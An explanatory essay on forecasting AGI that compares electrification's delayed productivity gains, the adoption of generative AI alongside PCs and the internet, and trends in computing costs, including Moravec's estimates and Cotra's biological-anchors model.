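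Owners who could afford the power still needed suitable machines and people who knew how to use them. Toolmakers had always designed machines to run on belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors, and engineers were still arguing for group drive, in which one motor ran several machines, in 1926. To make up for manufacturers' lack of expertise, the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors from 1905 and did the engineering work free. Economists use the term complementary investment for the buildings, skills and reorganization that a technology needs before it becomes profitable.

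The timing of unit drive is the weak point in this account, because nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used it. Devine uses the engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities to infer that it became common only after the First World War. Factories' power capacity per unit of capital supports this timing. It changed little between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36 percent in ten years, as we would expect if owners were replacing shared motors with many individual ones.

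### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the increase was not due to a few booming industries. Capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, and capital productivity tended to rise more in industries that had electrified more.

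That pattern fits electrification, but we can't use it to separate the effect of electrification from that of other changes. Assembly lines and mechanized materials handling spread in the same years, and labour became much more expensive. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped the flow. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to the combination of electric power and expensive labour. Higher wages would also have made old, labour-intensive plants more expensive to run, so replacing them would have become profitable sooner.

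Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, because they could copy methods that American factories had already worked out. Britain's productivity gains were smaller than America's, however. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before 1914. Real wages had jumped in Britain too, so expensive labour alone can't explain the American surge in productivity.

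David and Wright suspect that schooling explains part of the difference. American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, who adapted easily to new routines, while British apprenticeships declined and nothing replaced them. This explanation is hard to test because Britain also had an overvalued currency and lost export markets. But the comparison shows that fast diffusion (the spread of a technology after it first works) doesn't guarantee a large gain in productivity.

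### Faster gains near hydropower

National averages could conceal early gains in places where electricity was cheap. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, looked for such gains in census data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Early electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants, and the advantage faded beyond about 70 kilometres. They therefore made a double comparison of growth since 1890:

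effect = (energy-intensive industries − other industries, near hydropower) − (the same difference elsewhere)

Comparing industries within an area removes advantages they all share, such as a navigable river. Subtracting the same difference between industries in other areas removes nationwide trends, such as faster progress in steel. What remains should be the effect of nearby hydropower on the industries that needed power most.

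Energy-intensive industries near hydropower gained quickly. Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use with one at the 25th. In 1880, before electricity reached factories, nearby hydropower made no difference to their relative output per worker. By 1900 it had raised the relative output per worker of the more energy-intensive industry by 4 percent. The gain reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When they ignored location and compared industries nationally, the gains appeared only in 1930, which matches the long delay that David described.

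They conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity rather than the need to reorganize. Firms near hydropower reorganized within about ten years of electricity's arrival. These firms used more capital per worker, employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and divided the work among more occupations.

This seriously qualifies David's account. He and Wright had already named expensive power as one cause of the delay, but gave more weight to owners' reluctance to scrap old factories. The new evidence suggests owners could adapt fairly fast once electricity was cheap.

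The census data don't rule out that old factories mattered, however, because they are totals for each industry and area and can't distinguish an old mill that converted from a new one built around motors. Several of Devine's early adopters near Niagara Falls were new factories. Fiszbein and colleagues find no increase in the number of establishments, which is evidence against a wave of new firms, but existing firms may still have replaced their buildings.

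The two studies also measure different things. Output per worker can rise because each worker has more machinery, and capital per worker did rise near hydropower. The 1920s surge was in total factor productivity, and factories then needed less capital per unit of output. The advantage of nearby hydropower also stopped growing after 1920, so it can't explain the later surge. The hydropower study is a working paper that the *Journal of Economic History* had asked Fiszbein and colleagues to revise.

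### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1989) wrote about dynamos in response to this puzzle, saying that the same had been true of them in 1900.

The puzzle lasted another decade. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reported that American output per hour in private business outside farming grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, but by only 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 1996. Some economists blamed the slowdown on poor statistics, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David argued that the economy was in a long transition.

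Another explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. An input's direct contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth (0.9 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.15). Their small share of income explains why computers contributed little, but not why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed.

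David and Wright point to how companies used computers. Many firms added personal computers to their mainframes and used them largely as terminals, much as factory owners had added motors to their line shafts. Office workers produced better-looking documents, but companies changed little about how they organized the work.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how such a transition can distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work and train the others, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although those ten workers are creating something of value. Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but they mostly leave out a better way of working. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units.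 Measured productivity is now 15 percent above its starting point, which overstates the gain in efficiency because part of it is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Weak productivity figures can precede a later rise, as the J-curve shows, but they are equally compatible with a technology that never raises productivity. To tell the two cases apart, economists need direct evidence of what firms are building and learning, but official statistics record spending on these activities worst.

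The gains from computers eventually appeared, after a delay about as long as electricity's, but they didn't last as long. Output per hour began growing faster in about 1997, and by January 2000 David put the rate near 2 percent a year, though many economists still thought the improvement might be temporary. Growth stayed fairly strong for several years and slowed again in the mid-2000s. David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

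### Using the delay in a forecast

The length of the electrical delay depends on the starting point. The surge began 36 years after the first factory motor and 24 years after the Niagara power plant opened. The first gains near hydropower came within a few years of usable alternating current. A forecaster therefore can't add a fixed "electricity lag" to a date for AGI. David and Wright gave a similar warning about computers in 1999. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge must come or would follow the path of the 1920s.

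A forecaster can instead consider each cause of the delay separately, asking whether AI is expensive or hard to obtain, whether adopting it would require firms to scrap systems that still work, and how much firms would have to reorganize to use it. How far these obstacles apply to AI is disputed.

AGI could also directly affect a larger share of costs in many firms than the electric motor did. Devine estimates that powering machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Just replacing steam engines with motors could therefore save very little, and owners had to redesign the factory to gain more. Cognitive labour is a much larger cost in many firms. If AGI could do that work more cheaply, it might have visible effects even where firms changed little else. Electrification is probably a better guide to AI tools that speed up small parts of a job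 than to AGI.

This history doesn't help date the invention of AGI, because everything that held factory owners back affected their use of motors that already existed. But the long delay makes flat productivity figures poor evidence that AGI is still far away. In 1919, productivity was nearly flat in an industry that already ran mostly on electricity.

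## Is AI spreading faster than electricity, computers and the internet did?

After the first generators at Niagara Falls went into service, American factories took more than twenty years to get half their power from electric motors. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) appears to have spread much faster. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used it for their jobs. But the comparison depends on when we start counting, and it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day.

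### Four technologies on one clock

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare electricity, personal computers, the internet and AI at equal ages. They count each technology's age from what they take to be its first usable product: the power line from Niagara to Buffalo in 1896, the first mass-market PCs in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

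They also date the breakthroughs behind three of these technologies: Edison's lamp and power station (1879–82) for electricity, the microprocessor (1971) for computing, and the image-recognition system AlexNet (2012) for AI. By these dates, electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to product, while computing and AI took six each. PCs and AI then took about four more years to reach what Esposito and Zhang call a mass standard, with the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

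Generative AI has spread faster than PCs and electricity did, and about as fast as the internet. Seven years after the first PCs, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work. Seven years after GPT-2, 45 percent used generative AI at work, a level that PCs took sixteen years to reach. The internet reached 42 percent in six years. Outside work, between 39 and 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Internet access took five years to reach that share of households, PCs took 22 and electricity took 26.

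Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that supplies AI developers with training data from human experts, so they have a commercial interest in AI's success. But they took their usage figures from government surveys and from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Esposito and Zhang chose the starting dates themselves, and those dates strongly affect the result.

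### Starting from ChatGPT instead

GPT-2 is an odd choice for the first usable product, because it was a research model that continued a user's text, often incoherently, and hardly anyone used it at work. ChatGPT is a better choice. The table shows how long each technology took to reach a given share of workers, counted from each of the two stages.

| Share of workers using it | Years from first usable product | Years from mass standard |
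|---|---|---|
| PCs, 25% | 7 | 3 |
| PCs, 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 26% | 5 | no separate date |
| Internet, 42% | 6 | no separate date |
| Generative AI, 33% | 5 | 1.6 |
| Generative AI, 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

AI is spreading much faster than the PC did, whether we count from GPT-2 or ChatGPT. It is spreading about as fast as the internet did if we count from GPT-2, but about twice as fast if we count from ChatGPT, since only 16 percent of workers used the internet at work in 1997 and 26 percent in 2000. The internet figures are a little suspicious because they jump by 16 points between 2000 and 2001 and then don't change for two years, which suggests that the surveys changed as well as people's habits.

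The claim that AI moved from breakthrough to product as quickly as computing is weaker still. That step took ten years if the breakthrough was AlexNet in 2012 and the first usable product was ChatGPT. But AlexNet only recognized images, and researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. Depending on which events we choose, the step took anywhere from less than two years to ten.

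AI was also easier to start using than its predecessors. A PC was expensive, and using the internet at work required both a PC and a connection. By 2022 most office workers had both, and they could try ChatGPT free in a browser. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes AI as spreading faster than most technologies in history, but points out that technologies in general have been spreading faster over time. We would therefore expect some of AI's lead from any technology launched in 2022.

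Growth in adoption has also slowed. The share of workers using generative AI rose from almost zero to a third in the twenty months after ChatGPT's release, then by only another 12 percentage points in about two years.

### Workers, firms and hours

A much smaller share of firms than of workers use AI, at least by the official count. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did by October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17 percent. Most of that jump came from the new question rather than a sudden rush to adopt AI. By October 2026 the figure was 24 percent, according to Esposito and Zhang. The share rose by about three points a year under the old question and by between seven and eight under the new one.

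Employees can use a chatbot without their employer deciding to adopt one, which probably explains part of the gap between 24 and 45 percent. A count of businesses also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank. The two kinds of survey largely agree on where AI is common, though they can differ on how common it is. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' reports with firms' reports across 303 combinations of industry and country and found a correlation of 0.86.

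Neither survey measures how much work people do with AI. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, notes that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it figured in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A rough equivalent for electricity is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which was under 5 percent three years after the Niagara line opened and about 10 percent after eight. By these measures, AI in 2024 was not clearly ahead of electricity at a similar age.

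Hours matter because they limit the effect on the economy:

rise in output per hour ≈ share of work hours that involve AI × productivity gain in those hours

If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. A rise of 0.1 percent would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the statistics.

People probably use AI for longer now than they did then. In a survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), most users said it helped with their work for a significant part of the day. But those are workers' own estimates, and they cover only people who already use AI.

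### More activity, little change in output

Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can help with the work of starting one. If those firms were growing quickly, new establishments should have added more jobs in the industries most exposed to language models than in comparable ones, but through the first quarter of 2026 they had not. Existing establishments in the exposed industries did not cut significantly more jobs either.

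Studies of individual workers have produced different results. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption, and their data rule out effects larger than 2 percent. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Both findings could be right, because a fall in hiring of young people in a few occupations would barely change an industry's totals.

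Esposito and Zhang use a model to work out what the flat payroll figures can rule out. They suppose that AI gets 50 percent more out of each unit of compute. If the improvement reaches the whole economy at once, firms cut paid hours by about 4.6 percent almost immediately, and no such drop has occurred. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent before they recover. Payroll statistics can't detect so small a dip, so they fit both a slow transformation and no transformation at all. (The size of the improvement is an assumption, so the result doesn't show how strong AI's actual effect has been.)

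Some of the gains may never appear in GDP. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used Americans' browsing records to track how their time online changed after they began using ChatGPT. They spent as much time as before on productive tasks, such as studying and looking for jobs, but more on digital leisure. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT making the tasks quicker and people using the saved time for leisure, which would make them better off without raising GDP.

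### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transformation in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but they think this will take decades because a new technology passes through several stages, and a different factor limits the speed of each.

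Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organizations and laws.

Invention advances as fast as research does. Innovation is slower than test scores suggest, because a model that does well on a test may still not make a useful product. Early adopters then have to learn what the tool is good for and change their habits. The last stage often requires many people to agree on a change, which may never happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even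 though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

They add that AI often speeds up tasks that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already made them fast. In some fields, competition may cancel out the benefit of the extra speed. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many briefs, neither gains an advantage and the court has more to read.

The same guide warns against confusing deployment, which gives people access to a capability, with diffusion, which requires them to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

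The example of the reasoning models also counts against them. They say use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Most users had never bothered to pick a model from a menu, and one software update meant they no longer had to. Changing how a hospital makes diagnoses is much harder, so the example of the doctors is better evidence for their view.

This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They also describe their thesis as almost tautological, since few people would deny that a technology must be used before it has effects. That makes the thesis hard to test. They expect the transformation to take decades but give no date for AGI, a concept they consider so imprecise that people may not know even afterwards whether someone has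 built it.

### Can AI get round the speed limits?

Their critics reply that AI reaches people through the cloud. Factory owners had to buy motors and wait for power lines, while OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because access was just one of many obstacles. Their original essay, as quoted in the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, took up the usual comparison with the PC. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, against 20 percent within three years for the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these figures ignore hours of use and the high price of a PC. AI still spread faster, and the PC's price explains why.

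AI might also do the work of installing itself. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to build its models into their products. An AGI could by definition do most of what those engineers do, so a shortage of experts would no longer slow adoption. Other obstacles would remain. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. In early 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argued that even if AI can improve itself, firms will not adopt it at the same accelerating rate. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) cites this argument with approval.

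New firms have no old systems to replace and no staff to retrain, so they can avoid some of these obstacles, much as a new factory could be designed around electric motors. But new firms take time to become a large part of the economy. In Esposito and Zhang's data, companies that first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. If AI spreads mainly through new companies, a transformation should still take many years, unless those companies grow much faster than companies did in the computer era.

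The most important reply for forecasting AGI is that developers can use AI inside their own companies first. They don't need customers to do this, and most of the rules that slow adoption in hospitals and banks don't apply to them. If AI speeds up their research, they could build much more capable systems while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

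According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, much of this depends on whether developers can build advanced AI in a laboratory or need feedback from its use in the world. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but nobody can tell whether a new way of running a company works without trying it for a while. If AGI requires a lot of this real-world feedback, slow adoption would also delay its invention. But developers may get enough feedback from a few customers, in which case the rest of the economy could still lag far behind.

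### The argument in 2026

The two sides have moved closer together on economics and further apart on danger. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that he agrees with them about jobs. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that looked vulnerable. But Thompson thinks that AI's risks are abnormal, because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that these risks justify extraordinary government action.

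Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about the government action, but they accept that their argument about slow diffusion doesn't apply to misuse. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. An AI capability could therefore do serious damage long before it affects productivity statistics.

Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) have improved a lot. Google said in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help.

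*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of the original essay's predictions have failed or soon will. That may be true of its predictions about what AI can do, but the economic figures for 2026 don't refute the essay's central claim that AI's effects will be slow. They don't confirm it either, because they would look much the same so far if a fast transformation were to begin in 2027.

### What adoption can and can't date

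The adoption record is most useful for estimating how soon people would start using a new capability once a company offers it. ChatGPT's history suggests that a third of workers might try a cheap, general-purpose AI product within two years. AGI may spread more slowly. Chatbots are free to try, but a system could cost as much as the person it replaces and still count as AGI, and at that price most firms would have little reason to adopt it quickly. Chips and electricity could also be too scarce to supply everyone who wanted to use it.

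The record is less helpful for estimating when AI might transform the economy. Hours of use and measured output are more relevant to that question, but so far they cover too few years to show a trend. They also describe tools that help people with parts of their jobs. A system that could do whole jobs might spread more slowly, because it would meet more legal and political resistance, or it might have large effects with fewer users, because each user could hand over much more work.

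We can't use adoption figures or the history of factory motors to predict when the first AGI will arrive. But slow adoption could delay it by depriving developers of revenue or feedback from real use. The length of the delay would depend on how much revenue and feedback they need.

Governments therefore need different evidence for different decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and say labour policy can respond to effects seen in the job market. A government that waited for productivity statistics before preparing for AI-assisted attacks would probably start too late.

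## What does the growth of computing power say about when AGI could arrive?

Forecasters rely on computing more than on any other technology to estimate when AGI will arrive, as opposed to when it will spread through the economy. Progress in computing is easy to measure and has lasted for generations. But to get a date from this trend, forecasters must also estimate how much compute AGI requires, and that estimate has always been the weak part of the forecast.

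### A century and a half of cheaper calculation

The longest record comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007). He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person working by hand. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

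Very little of this growth in computing power happened before the Second World War. Until the 1940s, computing improved by roughly 3 percent a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. In 1909 the Burroughs company claimed that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without. Progress sped up in about 1944, when electronic machines arrived. The cost of a computation fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47 percent a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.) Even a careful extrapolation in 1940 from ninety years of data would not have predicted this acceleration.

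Nordhaus compared computers with people by linking one performance test to the next. Errors could have built up along the way, because computers now do things no clerk ever did. To check, he had an ordinary PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on his index, which is very close for such a long chain of tests.

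The decline continued after his series ended. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that computation kept getting cheaper, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. According to a summary of their work by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2023), the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold over two decades, depending on the test. A 10-fold fall means 12 percent more computing per dollar each year, and a 1,000-fold fall means a doubling every two years.

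### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue, and later slowed the forecast to about every two years. Economists use "Moore's law" more generally for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage a year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*mt*)

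Here *m* is the yearly rate of decline. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in 1936. Wright's law, or the learning curve, ties cost to how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−*w*).

The two laws have different implications for AI. Under Moore's law, chips get cheaper over time regardless of how many are made, while under Wright's law they get cheaper because people make more of them. If Wright's law holds, a slump in orders would slow progress and a construction boom would speed it up.

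*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and several alternatives on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It fitted each law to the data available at past dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only slightly. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

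The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws are hard to separate. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*, the laws are equivalent, with *w* = *m*/*g*. Suppose production to date grows by 40 percent a year and cost falls by 10 percent a year. Production then doubles about every two years, and cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling. Both laws fit these figures perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production in almost every case, so a forecaster worried about an investment bust can't use their data to learn what would happen to chip prices if production stopped growing.

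### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by the usual percentage plus or minus a shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The typical error in the logarithm of cost after τ years is then

*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

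Here *K* is the size of the yearly shocks and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend (not the rate of decline above). The τ term accounts for shocks that accumulate over time, and the τ²/*m* term for the possibility that the forecaster misjudged the trend from the start, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

They tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula implies, but they were larger than it implies at every length, because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster. They corrected for this with one extra parameter, which widens the forecast range.

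Their transistor data cover 38 years, with a trend of −0.50 a year in the logarithm (a price fall of 39 percent) and yearly shocks of 0.24. Their own worked example was solar panels, but the corrected formula gives these forecasts for transistors:

| Years ahead | Best guess: times cheaper | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 to 55 |
| 10 | 150 | 15 to 1,500 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 600 to 820,000 |

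After ten years, the price of computing could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. Because the price falls so fast, a tenfold error equals only about four and a half years of normal progress. At 20 years the error is nearly fortyfold, or about seven years of progress. An AGI forecast that was off by only a few years over two decades would be a remarkable success.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their error ranges therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. The ranges also might not cover a break like the one in the 1940s, though the measured errors do include the effect of smaller breaks in the data.

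### Moravec and the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much computing power human-level intelligence needs. Moravec started with the retina because its function is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If it does about as much computation for its size, matching it takes about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

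Moravec had one independent check on his estimate of the brain's computing power: Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody knows the actual fraction.

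He also argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, because people are plentiful and supercomputers were more useful for other work. Extrapolating the price of computing, he expected the hardware to reach that price in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts compared it with actual prices and found that computing was about three times as expensive as his curve implied, which put it less than two years behind at the pace he had assumed. In 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 graphics card that could do about 83 trillion operations a second. Its price was less than $1,000 in 1998 money and its speed was close to Moravec's target, although a graphics card reaches such speeds only on work it can split into many parallel pieces.

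He was also right that AI would learn mostly from examples. He suggested that developers might train it on central machines a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot. Such a machine would do about 8 × 10^23 operations in three months, two to three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

But the $1,000 machine arrived without human-level AI. Moravec had estimated when hardware would be powerful enough to run a human-level mind, assuming very efficient programs, but he had not explained how anyone would write those programs. In the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Both were partly right. AI needed far more computing power than McCarthy thought, but it also needed new ideas, and trends in the price of computing couldn't predict when those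 would come.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power required was never firm either. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had estimated a trillion operations a second by counting switching events in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion. The last two estimates differ tenfold because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The higher requirement would have pushed back his date, but computing had been getting cheaper faster than he expected, so the date hardly moved after the 1980s.

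### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" made this approach much more thorough. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in his explainer *Biological Anchors*. Cotra asked when someone could afford to *train* a transformative system, which takes far more compute than running one. In her model this becomes possible when

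dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms

The three terms on the left are measurable trends, and the term on the right is the anchor. Cotra used six anchors, including the lifetime amount (10^24 FLOP) and the evolutionary amount (10^41 FLOP) that also appear in Davidson's model. Other anchors started from how much compute present-day neural networks would need if they were as large as the brain. She weighted the anchors and got a median forecast of about 2050.

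These anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. If progress came only from transistors getting cheaper at the rate in Farmer and Lafond's data, moving from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 78 years. Extrapolating the price for a decade produced an error of less than a factor of five, so better price data could do almost nothing to narrow the forecast.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) credits the report with predicting the AI boom and the continued improvement of larger models, when many critics doubted both. But he thinks its date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and he says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

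The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. According to his retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and on FLOP per dollar but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was 200 percent. Over ten years, 30 percent annual growth makes the same compute go 14 times as far, and 200 percent makes it go 59,000 times as far. In Cotra's model, spending doubled about every two years and hardware per dollar about every two and a half, so together they would have taken about 13 years to make up the difference.

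Her 30 percent came mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. The study's result works out at 72 percent a year, more than twice what she assumed. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and image recognition was by then an easy task.

Cotra had moved her median forecast to about 2040 in 2022, well before this retrospective. In late 2023, in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question and knew the same trends.

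Critics take this as a reason to reject the method. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the compute required for AGI is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to the same paper, Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. This seems the right way to use the model. Cotra's equation helps people see where they disagree, but the brain and evolution tell us little about how much compute a particular training method will need.

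### The record of past predictions

Some forecasters extended growth curves to machine intelligence long before anyone had good data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he took the doubling rate of coal extraction as evidence of a general law of acceleration, which he later applied to thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

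AI researchers did not do much better. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By his deadline in the mid-1980s, AI researchers typically used computers that did a million instructions a second, which Moravec later estimated was a hundred million times too slow. A rough estimate of the hardware needed would have been enough to reject Simon's date, though not to produce a better one.

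Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) looked for a pattern in 95 dated predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is suspiciously convenient, because it is soon enough to be exciting but so far off that few people will check whether the prediction came true.

The data are too weak to prove that forecasters choose dates for this reason. The predictions came from whatever books, articles and interviews the collectors could find, which favours people who make bold claims. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague statements into single years. Most of the deadlines had not passed, so nobody could check those predictions. The pattern is a good reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at "twenty years", but it isn't evidence that the next such forecast will fail. Moravec, for instance,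 first predicted the 2020s more than thirty years ahead, and he was still giving much the same date when it was twenty years away.

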